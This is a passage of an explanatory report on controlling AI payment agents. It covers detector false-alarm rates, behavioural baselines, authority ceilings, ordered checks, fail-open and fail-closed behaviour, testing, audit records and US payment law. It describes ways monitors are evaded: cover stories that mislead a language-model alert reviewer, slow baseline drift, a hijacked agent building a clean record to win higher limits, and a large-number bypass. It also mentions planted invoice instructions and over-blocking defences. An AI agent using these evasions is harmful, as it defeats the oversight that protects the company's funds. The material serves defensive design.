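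Improving the detection rate barely changes this. Even if the detector caught all 10 unauthorised actions, only 10 of 1,010 alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal actions. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and it applies equally to agents.

F1 scores are hard to carry over from a test to an office because they depend on how common abnormal traces are. The published figures for TraceAegis imply that about half of the traces in its final test were abnormal, and that it raised around 21 false alarms on 300 normal purchasing traces, a rate of 7%. If only one trace in 1,000 were abnormal, the same detector would catch about nine of the 10 abnormal traces in every 10,000 and raise about 700 false alarms. Its F1 score would fall from 0.93 to about 0.03.

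### What a detector finds within ten false alarms a day

Canale measures how many attacks a detector finds before it has raised ten false alarms in a day. The November 2026 study is mostly simulated. Its artificial company, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems, has 200 people, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. These events include 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

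| Method | False alarms a day | All attacks found | Found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack patterns | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behavioural baselines alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Order of actions alone | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Rules and baselines combined, with frequent signals discounted | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same with tuned rules and signals linked by identity | 19 | 71% | 71% |

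Baselines of past behaviour are close to useless on their own for a small team, but they help when a system combines them with other signals. Tuning the rules means switching them off for the people and machines that keep triggering them harmlessly.

Linking by identity means that a signal about a laptop also counts, at 40% of its weight, towards its owner and anything else closely connected to it. Canale tested the effect of the links by removing them and keeping the same signals. With no more than ten false alarms a day, the links raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that left evidence in several layers of the company's systems, and from 63% to 66% for attacks visible in only one layer. For the accounts agent, this would mean connecting its payments, its logins and the clerk's own account, so that small oddities in each could add up.

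The links depend on accurate records of who owns what. When Canale removed the device inventory, the system treated a person and their laptop as two separate suspects, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%.

A language model can also review the alerts to reduce false alarms. In one of Canale's tests, this removed about 90% of the false alerts. But it also closed real ones, leaving between 31% and 44% of the attacks already detected with no alert. Attackers could make this worse by writing a plausible cover story into a field they controlled, for instance that a production team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix.

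Canale got better results by letting fixed rules decide which alerts the model could dismiss. The rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people and let the model dismiss others only when its stated confidence was high. With Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its judgement. In three newly generated simulations it dismissed four of 23, so the earlier result was partly luck.

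The complete system's biggest weakness was unfamiliar attacks. It found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types held out from tuning. This is disappointing, since the main attraction of behavioural detection is that nobody has to foresee the attack. However, the system also relies on tuned rules, so the drop does not show how well the baselines work on their own.

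Canale calls the positive results best cases. The simulated logs are complete, and the artificial company suffers dozens of attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. The share of attacks that one version of the system found within the limit also fell from 62% to 32% when the number of people and the traffic increased tenfold.

### Weak results on real logs

Canale also used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and include a known exercise in which testers posed as attackers. People there often log in to a machine for the first time for ordinary reasons, and novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day. Even when 100 false alarms a day were allowed, only one alert contained any evidence of the testers' activity, and that evidence covered 19 of 169 cases.

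Ghantasala and colleagues got poor results on the same records. They scored each user's activity for each day and set the threshold to produce about ten alerts a day. Roughly one alert in 20 was real, and the alerts caught 12% of the days on which the testers had used an account. Their detector ranked a random attack day above a random ordinary day 73% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple rule that counted new destinations. Because the researchers kept every compromised account but only a tenth of the others, the share of real alerts would probably be even lower in the full data.

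Both negative results come from one laboratory's logs, which are more than ten years old. The logs came from a single system, so there was little to link by identity. The results don't prove that baselines would fail for a payment agent, whose work is probably more repetitive than a scientist's. But a company should test a detector on its own logs before relying on a vendor's accuracy figures.

### When the baseline is missing, outdated or misleading

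A new agent has no history. Ghantasala and colleagues handle new employees by starting from the average for their role and moving towards the person's own record as it grows:

baseline = (n × own average + κ × role average) / (n + κ)

where n is the number of events so far and κ sets how quickly the person's own record takes over. Suppose κ is 100, and a new agent has made 25 payments averaging €2,000 in a role where the average is €6,000. Its baseline is then €5,200. They also switch off the novelty signals at first, since otherwise everything a new employee did would look suspicious. This means that a thief who gets an agent's key in its first week has less chance of being noticed.

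Agents that exist for only one task never build up a history of their own. The company can link the baseline of past behaviour to an agent's lasting name and role rather than to each run, but it must then keep the runs comparable.

Updates make an agent's requests less comparable with its past behaviour. After a change of model, the agent may call tools in a different order or make fewer calls, so the old baseline may no longer fit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists other changes with the same effect, including new memories, new instructions, an added tool and a helper agent with a different prompt. It proposes that each grant should list the kinds of change after which it stays valid. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the agent's next request were within its limits. A company could also run a new version on past tasks before release to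 collect at least some history for it.

Ordinary changes in the business also cause false alarms. In Canale's simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised the number of false alarms from 317 to 393 a day when the system used baselines alone. With the combined system, the number rose only from 30 to 35, because one new signal was usually not enough to trigger an alert.

A baseline that keeps adapting has the opposite problem, because a patient attacker can gradually change what counts as normal. Suppose a fraudster who controls the agent begins with false payments of €500 and raises them by 5% a week. No payment is far above those of the previous fortnight, yet after a year they have reached about €6,300. Leaving flagged events out of the baseline doesn't help if nothing was flagged. Comparing the latest month with the same month a year earlier might help, and the €10,000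 limit in the agent's role would at least cap each payment.

Attackers can also imitate normal conduct from the start, as the Bybit thieves did when they kept to a developer's working hours. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested a statistical detector called OpenSearch on 75 login scenarios they had created on a test network. It missed 74.5% of the anomalies. It caught three of the 20 borderline ones, where the suspicious behaviour was less obvious. Its published accuracy implies that it raised no false alarms, so a more sensitive setting might have caught more anomalies.

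A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did much better in the same study and caught 16 of the 20 borderline cases. Henshaw and Karmakar gave it a description of each scenario and a list of behavioural cues to consider, which is more help than it would get from raw logs.

Some unauthorised actions look normal. For example, when an agent pays a supplier that the company has already decided to drop, the amount, account, hour and machine may all be the same as usual. Comparing the payment with past ones won't reveal the problem, because they don't reflect the company's decision.

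### Behavioural twins

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a more general limit. The paper is about finding AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. Such an agent typically keeps a connection to an outside service open and runs commands on the laptop, but so do many ordinary programming tools. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, for example in which outside service they use.

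Their argument takes only a few lines. They describe a running program p as a pair,

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β is its behaviour and ι its identity, including the identity of the services it contacts. If programs a and b are twins, then β(a) = β(b), so any detector f that looks only at behaviour must give both the same result:

f(a) = f(b)

If a is an unapproved agent and b is a harmless script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

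Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, each run five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also looked at which service each program contacted, flagged none of the twins and found each agent in most of its runs. The test is too small to give reliable accuracy figures, but a few clear cases are enough to support the argument.

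A thief with a payment agent's key could run a copy of its software and pay the usual supplier at the usual time, and the copy's behaviour would match the original's. To tell them apart, the payment system would need to check which machine is calling, or require proof that the caller holds a key that can't leave the company's server. Two clerks may also ask the same agent for identical payments when only one of them has the authority to request them. Their requests differ in the token and the grant, and more behavioural data won't reveal that difference.

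Real programs rarely behave exactly alike, and Canale and Soulis accept that richer measurements, such as the timing of a language model's replies, might separate many that look similar. They point out that identity is also insufficient on its own, because a connection to a language model service shows that a program uses AI but not whether it acts on the machine, so their detector looks for both the connection and the actions. Identity checks can also fail. On the workstation they tested, the record linking some connections to a named service lasted only one to five minutes, and an agent that ran intermittently showed up in about one scan in three.

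### Whether a good record should earn more authority

A company might also want to reward an agent's good behaviour, for instance by allowing larger payments after it has made 200 without a problem. Zhang and Zhang cite guidance from Amazon Web Services, the security company KnowBe4 and the Cloud Security Alliance as examples of frameworks that give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable.

Zhang and Zhang accept this only below a ceiling that no record can raise. In their model, the user sets the ceiling when issuing the grant, and

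active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow only if the evidence meets conditions set in advance, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The accounts agent might start with payments of up to €2,000 and move to €5,000 after a good month, but it could not exceed its €10,000 ceiling unless someone entitled to raise it did so.

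Zhang and Zhang's main reason is that an agent helps produce its own record. An attacker who controls the agent could make harmless payments until the limit rises and then steal the larger amount. A record of competent work also doesn't show that an agent can resist planted instructions, or that its next version will behave the same way. The company should therefore plan for a loss of up to €10,000 per payment from the first day, even while the active limit is €2,000. They think a lower limit can count as a security guarantee only if raising it requires something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

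Good records are also weaker evidence than they look. After 200 payments without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes future payments resemble past ones, but a higher payment limit gives fraudsters more reason to try.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, is more favourable to expanding an agent's authority. Authority shrinks when the evidence for it weakens and recovers or grows when new evidence arrives, within a ceiling set by the principal. Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. A trading agent may have passed a valid test in calm markets, but that test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a crash, so its limits should fall during one even though the agent hasn't changed. The same distinction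 would stop a new model from automatically inheriting its predecessor's record.

Both proposals let an agent's authority grow but set a ceiling on it. They differ mainly in emphasis. Zhang and Zhang stress how little an agent's own record can guarantee, while Shajari stresses keeping authority in line with current evidence. Neither can show how well its approach works in practice, because Zhang and Zhang present a formal model without measurements and Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading.

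A stricter company could let an agent's record reduce its authority but never increase it. That would remove any reason to build up a false record. But the company would have to choose the agent's full authority at the start, when it knows least about the agent, or keep the limits low and send many harmless payments to approvers, who would soon tire of them. Gradually increasing the agent's authority up to a fixed maximum seems better, as long as the evidence comes from the payment system's records and someone other than the agent's user checks a sample.

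Reducing an agent's authority can also cause problems. Zhang and Zhang allow it freely because it can't make a harmful payment possible. But if 99% of alerts are false, a system that cuts the agent's limit after every alert will mostly delay legitimate payments. An attacker could also trigger alerts deliberately to stop the company from paying its suppliers. Cutting the limit only after a strong combined signal, and restoring it once someone has investigated, would reduce both problems.

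## Combining the checks into one decision and testing it

A behavioural alert can hold up a payment, but the payment system still needs a rule for when one check passes and another fails. It also needs an order for running the checks and a rule for when it can't get the information for one of them.

### The order of checks

For a supplier payment, this order would work:

| Check | What it needs | If that is missing |
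|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential | The token or signature, the issuer's public key, the revocation status | Refuse |
| 2. Agent and principal | Both names, and a record that both are still active | Refuse |
| 3. Role | The agent's role and the clerk's own limit, looked up now | Refuse |
| 4. Grant and policy | The state of the grant, the invoice, the supplier's account and the date it last changed | Refuse |
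| 5. Running totals | What the agent has paid, reserved or may have paid under the grant | Refuse |
| 6. Behaviour | Recent payments, the machine and the hour | Lower the payment limit and hold anything above it |
| 7. Approval | A valid approval of this exact payment, if check 4 or 6 calls for one | Hold until a deadline, then refuse |
| 8. Execution | The payment about to go out, and the current state of everything above | Refuse |

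The first four checks only read records, so their order affects how quickly a bad request fails but not whether it fails. Check 5, on the totals, sets money aside, and check 7, the approval, takes up somebody's time. The totals come first so that nobody has to consider a payment the grant can't cover. The money stays reserved while the approver decides, which may block other payments, so the hold needs a deadline.

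Check 8 is necessary because an approver may take hours, and the agent's authority can change in that time. In Shajari's example, a system authorises a trading order under version 41 of an agent's authority and then queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The enforcement point rejects the old order, and the agent has to request authorisation again.

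*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a working system that Shaw built with a similar sequence. Oathpost evaluates every policy in two separate programs and gives no decision if they disagree or if any other step fails, with one exception. For roles that the company hasn't set to the strictest mode, it treats missing counters of recent calls as zero and marks the affected rules "not evaluated". A payment system that treated a missing running total for the grant as zero would let the third payment in request C through.

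Refusing an action whenever information is missing works only if that information is usually available. Surapani and colleagues warn that a system without reliable facts about purpose or sensitivity will either refuse too much or rely on facts from the model it is supposed to control. The company should therefore write rules about things it already records, such as invoices and account changes.

### Why a normal score cannot replace permission

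The rule for combining the results is short:

```
REFUSE  if any of checks 1 to 5 fails
ASK     if they pass, but a rule or an unusual score
        calls for an approval that nobody has given
ALLOW   otherwise
```

An unusual score can delay a payment, send it to a person or lower the limit on it. A normal score has no effect. Whatever the score is,

payments allowed ⊆ payments that pass checks 1 to 5

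A normal behaviour score shouldn't make up for a missing grant, because the score only estimates whether something is wrong, while the grant records what the company agreed to. If it could, a thief could get extra authority by imitating the agent. An unusual score shouldn't lead to automatic refusal either, because most alerts are likely to be false.

Surapani and colleagues recommend the same division. If a policy forbids sending personal data outside the company without approval, no risk score should override it. The score should decide only whether an otherwise permitted action needs another approval or more detailed logging.

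Some experimental evidence supports relying mainly on fixed rules. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue for controlling agents by measuring the risk they accumulate over a task. Their system nevertheless blocks any action that breaks a limit in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum amount. It also blocks tools that similar tasks haven't used before. If the agent merely makes more calls or uses more text than in 95% of similar past tasks, the system holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider.

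They switched these controls on in stages and tested them against planted instructions, using simulated telecoms tasks and the AgentDyn benchmark:

| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded, telecoms | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | AgentDyn tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Limits from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Also a list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
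| Also thresholds for unusual activity | 6.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

The limits in the request provided most of the protection. The thresholds made no difference to attacks on the telecoms tasks but stopped most of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn. The changes in task completion are well within the margin of error.

The thresholds are also easy to get past because the system raises the threshold by half after each intervention. After five interventions, it is about 7.6 times its original level. Asking an agent to reconsider may not help much if planted text has already misled it. Du and colleagues suggest that a live system could ask the user instead, which would suit payments better.

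### The case for a single risk score

Some designers propose combining all the checks into one score. Du and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which proposed making acceptable risk part of access decisions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that existing systems allow or deny requests without considering whether a particular combination of tool, data and action fits the agent's task. It proposes a composite score, with a check of the agent's intent when the score is high.

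*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) gives a formula:

score = min(100, action + resource + context + history + anomaly)

At the standard setting, the protocol approves requests that score up to 39, escalates those from 40 to 69 and refuses the rest. The same request in the same circumstances always gets the same score, so an auditor can reproduce each decision.

If a designer makes missing permission another term in the sum, worth, say, 35 points, a payment outside the grant would go through whenever everything else looked normal. Raising it to 100 points would turn it back into a fixed rule. The protocol already has some fixed rules. It always refuses agents at the lowest level of autonomy, and it temporarily blocks an agent after three refusals within ten minutes, whatever its next score.

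A system can also use a low score to grant permission. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a language model writes a policy for the agent's task and estimates the risk and its own uncertainty. If both are low enough, the system issues a token without human approval. In one example, the plan includes a firewall change with a risk of 9.5 out of 10, so the request goes to a security analyst.

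This makes sense for urgent technical work that nobody could have planned for, especially if someone can undo it. It is less suitable for payments, because the company can set the limits in advance and a misled model could approve a fraudulent one.

Du and colleagues say that risk-based access control has mostly remained a design idea, perhaps because roles worked well enough for people. Card companies do score purchases on a large scale, but a low fraud score doesn't raise the cardholder's credit limit.

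### The four requests

In a variant of request D, an employee of the supplier breaks into the server where the agent normally runs. At 10:30 the intruder makes the agent pay €8,000 to the supplier's usual account for an approved invoice. The clerk had decided to withhold payment because the goods arrived damaged, but hadn't recorded that decision.

| Check | A | B | C, third payment | D | Variant of D |
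|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential, agent and principal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Role | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grant and policy | Pass | Needs a second person | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Running totals | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Behaviour | Normal | One weak signal | Not run | Unusual hour and machine | Normal |
| Approval | Not needed | Waiting | Not run | Waiting | Not needed |
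| Verdict | **Pay** | **Hold** | **Refuse** | **Hold** | **Pay** |

Requests B and D are both on hold, but different people need to resolve them. For B, someone other than the clerk should call the supplier. For D, the agent's owner or the IT department can say whether the company moved the agent to a new machine, which a treasurer couldn't tell from the invoice. If nobody can explain the machine, the company should refuse the payment and replace the agent's key.

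The variant passes every check because the one fact that makes the payment unauthorised isn't in the company's records. If the clerk had marked the invoice as disputed, check 4 would have blocked the payment. The grant still limits the intruder to €20,000 and one supplier.

### Delay, refused work and upkeep

The automatic checks take little time. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) ran Oathpost on a laptop and measured a median decision time of 39.5 milliseconds when the check was part of the agent's own program and 91.8 milliseconds at a gateway in front of an MCP server. A check that uses a language model is slower. The one in *Governed MCP* (2026) takes about 360 milliseconds and handles one call at a time, so it can check fewer than three calls a second.

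Nobody would notice these delays in a supplier payment. But an agent that reads 5,000 files one after another would spend nearly eight minutes waiting for the gateway, or half an hour waiting for the model.

Recording decisions can also create a bottleneck. Oathpost saves each decision permanently before answering, and it has to save each customer's decisions one at a time. In Shaw's tests, it could handle about 58 decisions a second for a single customer without long delays. A finance department would rarely need that many, though a company with thousands of busy agents might.

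Wrongly refusing an agent's actions can stop it from completing its work, not just delay it. Du and colleagues found that some defences stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDyn by preventing the agent from doing much. With Progent, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks when not under attack, compared with 68.3% without a defence. Du and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and Progent might do better with policies written for those tasks. Still, a low attack success rate means little without the number of genuine tasks completed.

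The company also has to maintain its rules as suppliers, tools and staff change. To try a new policy on past requests, it needs a log of the facts as they stood at the time of each request. Otherwise the test might reject a payment made in May because the supplier changed its account in June.

Reusing earlier decisions saves time but requires similar care. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, allows reuse only when the action, the policy and the relevant state are the same. Every payment changes the running total, so the payment system can't reuse its decision on the previous one.

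### When a check cannot run

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when a check can't run, and fails open if it lets them through. Oathpost can do either. Its documentation recommends failing closed for every role whose policy it enforces, but by default it fails open and raises an alert. A company that turned on enforcement without changing this setting would let unchecked payments through during an outage.

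Shaw crashed the database, the decision service and the store of recent calls during tests with 17,810 calls. No call by an agent whose role had been set to enforced and fail-closed ran without a recorded decision to allow it.

Failing open is risky because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. In Shaw's study of interception points, one component couldn't process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it didn't send calls containing them to the decision service. It blocked these calls in fail-closed sessions, but in fail-open sessions it let them through and only added one to a counter for each. An agent in a fail-open session could therefore bypass the policy by including such a number in a call.

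Failing closed, which means blocking actions when a check can't be completed, lets an attacker stop work. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) acknowledges that cutting its agents off from the service that vouches for them can halt every agent in the affected area. It recommends backup connections and a second site for that service.

Some actions should remain available during an outage. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, refuses ordinary actions when a check fails, but still lets the robot stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a safe position or ask for help. For the accounts agent, the equivalents would be cancelling a queued payment and withdrawing a grant. The company would also need a manual way for two people to make urgent payments, such as wages.

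A failure in behavioural monitoring need not stop every payment, because the monitor never grants permission. If it stops working, the payment system could lower the limit to, say, €2,000 per payment and hold anything larger for approval. An attacker who disabled the monitor would then have less authority than before, and approvers wouldn't have to review every small payment.

### Lighter and heavier versions

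Running all eight checks every time an agent opens a file would be wasteful. Wei and Xiong suggest sorting actions by how easily someone can reverse them. Standing authority may cover reading, and changes that someone can undo with some effort or expense. Anything irreversible, which they say includes most spending, needs a grant that a person has freshly approved, with separation of duties. For the accounts agent, this could mean that a second person approves the clerk's €20,000 grant but doesn't have to approve each payment under it.

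| Version | Example | Checks | If a service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Reading a public price list, drafting an email | Credential, role and grant; occasional review of the log | May continue, with an alert |
| Standard | Paying a known account within the grant | All eight, with a person only if something looks unusual | Refuse, except that a missing behaviour score lowers the limit |
| Heavy | Paying a new account, deleting records, enlarging a grant | All eight, with a second person who checks separate evidence, and a delay before execution if possible | Refuse |

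Even an action that costs nothing can be risky, such as emailing the supplier file to a stranger. Someone could also split a large payment into many small ones to qualify for a lighter version, so the limits on totals should apply to all three versions.

### Testing the system before relying on it

The company can test all this on a copy of its payment system, with a simulated bank. Testers mix unauthorised requests of every type the company wants to stop into ordinary work. Several of the tests below adapt tasks that Wei and Xiong proposed in November 2026.

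| Failure | Test | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A deceived approver | Change the account number after the approver has confirmed the payment | The system refuses the payment |
| A stolen key or forged signature | Give a tester a working copy of the agent's key | No payment exceeds the written limits, and the new machine triggers a hold |
| Planted text | Add small print to an invoice naming a new account | No money goes there, and the agent still pays genuine invoices |
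| An agent that exceeds its task | Have two helpers each try to spend the last €9,500 of the grant at once | One payment goes out |
| Lapsed authority | Cancel the grant while a payment is in the queue | The queued payment fails |
| A lost reply | Let the bank accept a payment but drop its confirmation | The supplier gets paid once |
| A task split into pieces | Request eleven grants of €5 when the clerk's total is €50 | The system refuses the eleventh grant |

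In the other access-control paper from that month, Zhou and Zhang recommend judging what happened without requiring the agent to follow a particular plan. For example, an agent may match invoices in any order, as long as it stays within the grant. They would count blocked attempts, violations that went through, permitted plans that the system wrongly refused, and the times it interrupted people.

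*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds a category for actions on which the checks reached no verdict. Suppose testers plant 100 bad requests, and the system blocks 80, allows five and times out on 15. Counting the 15 as blocked would give a 95% success rate, though they may have gone through if the system fails open. The company should therefore also count how much money left the simulated bank. It also shouldn't count an action as blocked if the control let it run and then hid the result from the agent.

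Even if 20 varied attacks all fail, the true success rate of similar attacks could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Fixed rules are easier to test because testers can try values on either side of each limit. If the limit is €10,000, a payment of €10,000 should always pass and one of €10,000.01 should always fail.

Wei and Xiong measure revocation delay as the time from the cancellation of a grant to the last action the system accepts under it. If a manager cancels an agent's grant at 10:00:00 and the system accepts the agent's last payment at 10:00:04, the delay is four seconds. Testers should include queued payments, helpers on other servers and a service that is temporarily offline. They should report the longest delay, because an average could hide a long delay on an important payment.

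### Measuring what the agent could still do

A well-behaved agent can pass these tests while holding far too much authority. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to cover unauthorised actions the agent could take, even if it never attempts them.

A tester could use the accounts agent's credentials to request payments of four different amounts to both the current and old accounts of each of the company's 50 suppliers. Of these 400 requests, only those with the right supplier, the right account and an allowed amount should pass. Each request needs a matching approved invoice, so that a missing invoice doesn't hide a fault in another check.

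Wei and Xiong propose two measures of excess authority. One is the share of granted actions that the agent actually used. The other compares the grant C with M, the smallest set of actions that would have been enough:

over-grant = |C without M| / |C ∪ M|

Suppose a grant allows 40 kinds of action, the agent uses six, and five would have been enough. The agent used 15% of its authority, and the grant's over-grant score is 35/40, or 0.875, where 0 is perfect. These measures treat every action equally, so an unused right to read a price list counts as much as an unused right to delete the supplier file. Someone therefore still has to review the unused rights. M, the minimum the task needs, may also be hard to find, since testers can't always work out every way of doing the task.

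Testers should also try every route to the payment system. Shaw ran existing test cases and 1,360 generated ones through Oathpost's four interception points. All four produced the same results wherever Shaw could compare them, except for the fault with very large numbers, which only the generated cases revealed.

Shaw also planted faults in the code to see whether the tests would detect them. In 217 cases, the fault removed part of the request before it reached the decision service. In 97 of these, the decision stayed the same, and only a comparison of the recorded requests exposed the fault. For instance, if a fault removed the account number from an ordinary payment, the system might still allow the payment for the right amount.

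### Which parts have been measured in use

Surapani and colleagues found documented production use of OAuth, workload identities, roles, attribute rules and sandboxes. Signed delegation chains for agents existed only as prototypes, and researchers had tested information-flow tracking mainly on benchmarks. No mechanism they reviewed could limit how much information an agent gathers over a whole task. We can infer little from production use about how many unauthorised actions these systems stop.

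Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the whole sequence of checks in a working company. Field measurements cover some individual parts, such as the survey of authentication on live MCP servers and Anthropic's data on approvals in Claude Code. Shaw tested one system with artificial requests, and Du and colleagues used simulated tasks. Wei and Xiong say that nobody has yet validated their metrics at scale, and Zhou and Zhang offer their benchmark as a direction for future work.

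A company can collect its own evidence by starting in what Shaw calls observe mode, where the system records its decisions but blocks nothing. The finance department could run it this way alongside its existing controls through at least one month-end, and have someone investigate every payment the new system would have stopped. It could then enforce the rules for one supplier and add others as the number of wrongful refusals falls.

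## Keeping evidence and deciding who bears the loss

A payment system's log of its decisions is also evidence. If €8,000 goes to a thief, the company may have to show its bank, its insurer or a court what it had authorised. A system can make every decision correctly and still be unable to prove it a year later. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) treats auditability as a separate requirement from authentication and authorisation.

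### What the record must hold

Suppose the treasurer phones the supplier about request B, confirms the new account and approves the payment. The record might look like this:

```
principal:   clerk-117
agent:       ap-agent-03, software version 12, run 8841
grant:       G-2291, from clerk-117, active at 10:02:10
policy:      supplier-payments, version 37
facts used:  account changed 8 December by user 204;
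             nothing paid yet under the grant
approval:    treasurer-02, 09:58:32, for digest 7c1e...
action:      pay €8,000 to account 5520, invoice 318, digest 7c1e...
decision:    ALLOW, 10:02:10
outcome:     accepted by the bank, reference 66120, 10:02:11
previous:    digest of the record before this one
signature:   payment system
```

The record should include the policy version, because the company may have changed its rules by the time anyone asks. It should list the outcome separately, since a decision to allow a payment doesn't prove that the money moved. The company should also keep a copy of the screen the treasurer saw, because investigators of the Bybit theft had to infer what the signers had been shown. The record should leave out the token, because anyone who read the log could use it.

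If the agent passes work to helpers, each helper needs a similar record that points back to the grant. Bucci warns that a helper's part of the evidence may be lost if it shuts down, so helpers should write to a central log before they act. The chain of records has to lead back to a person or organisation, because nobody can usefully punish an agent.

The "previous" line makes later tampering visible. If record n has the contents r(n), its digest is

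d(n) = hash(d(n − 1), r(n))

If someone changes record 40, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 41. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later digest and sign the records again, so the company should regularly send the newest digest to someone outside the company, such as its auditor. These measures don't help if the record was already false when the payment system wrote it.

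### Why separate logs can be mismatched

Many companies record permissions in one system and completed actions in another. Bucci points out that usually nothing cryptographic links the two, and that only someone who owns both can merge them. Suppose one log shows that the treasurer approved an €8,000 payment at 09:58, and the bank's log shows two €8,000 payments just after 10:00. An investigator who matches them by time and amount could link the approval to the wrong payment.

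An attacker can create the same confusion deliberately, as in Bucci's example of the separately signed permissions and request. An auditor who later checked the two documents would have found both genuine. Putting both under a single signature fixed this, and meant that anyone entitled to check one document also had the other. In the record above, the approval and the action carry the same digest, and the payment system signs the whole entry.

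Words can also change meaning between organisations. A bank may log a payment as "authorised" when it has only checked a signature. The finance department should therefore compare the bank's statement with its own records every day. A payment on the statement with no matching record probably bypassed the organisation's own checks.

### Payment law and correct credentials

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs most transfers between businesses and their banks. The UCC is a model law that each state enacts, sometimes with changes. Section 4A-202 distinguishes authorised payment orders from verified ones. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. But an order that passes an agreed security procedure can bind the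 customer "whether or not authorized".

For a disputed payment, the rules work roughly like this:

1. If the company authorised the order, or agency law binds it, the company bears the loss.
2. If not, the bank bears the loss unless the two had agreed on a security procedure that was commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith. The bank must also have obeyed any agreement or instruction from the customer that limited which orders to accept.
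3. If the bank proves all this, the company can still recover by proving that the order didn't come, directly or indirectly, from certain people. They are anyone it had entrusted with payments or the security procedure, and anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained information from a source it controlled.

The third step comes from section 4A-203. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* reproduces the wording, under which it makes no difference how the thief got the information or whether the customer was at fault. A company therefore usually can't use this exception if its agent's key leaks from its own server, or if its clerk reads out a code to a caller posing as the bank. Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout* (2026) cites an FBI report that put losses from fake technical and customer support at more than $3 billion in 2025.

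A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering what the customer asked for, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The law also treats a procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one, and agreed to be bound by any order that passed it.

New York's current wording took effect on 3 June 2026. The bank now has to show that it met its own obligations under the procedure, and a customer's agreement no longer has to be on paper. The amended definition in the Code of Virginia adds that some checks are not security procedures by themselves, such as comparing a signature with a specimen or requiring an order to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number.

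### Three bank cases

Courts have applied these rules in cases where thieves had the right credentials. The outcomes differed because the courts also looked at what the banks knew and what the customers had agreed to.

Over seven days in May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. They took $588,851.26, of which the bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, according to the appeals court's opinion and Justia's *U.S. 1st Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. This left Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

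The bank had bought a system that met regulators' standard for multi-factor authentication. According to Pierce Atwood's *Bank's Security Measures Held "Commercially "Un"reasonable"*, the system gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Patco's payments typically scored between 10 and 214, and the first fraudulent one scored 790. A high score was supposed to trigger security questions, but in 2008 the bank had started asking them for every payment above $1, so a high score led to no extra check. Nobody at the bank reviewed the flagged payments or called Patco.

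The $1 threshold also made the questions less secure, because a customer who answers them for every payment gives keylogging software many chances to capture the answers. In *Patco Construction Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (Lynch, 2012), the appeals court held that these failures together, rather than any one of them, made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It reversed the judgment for the bank but sent the question of what Patco should have done back to the trial court. Dorsey (2012) saw this as "a ray of hope" for the bank. The parties settled before the trial court could decide the question.

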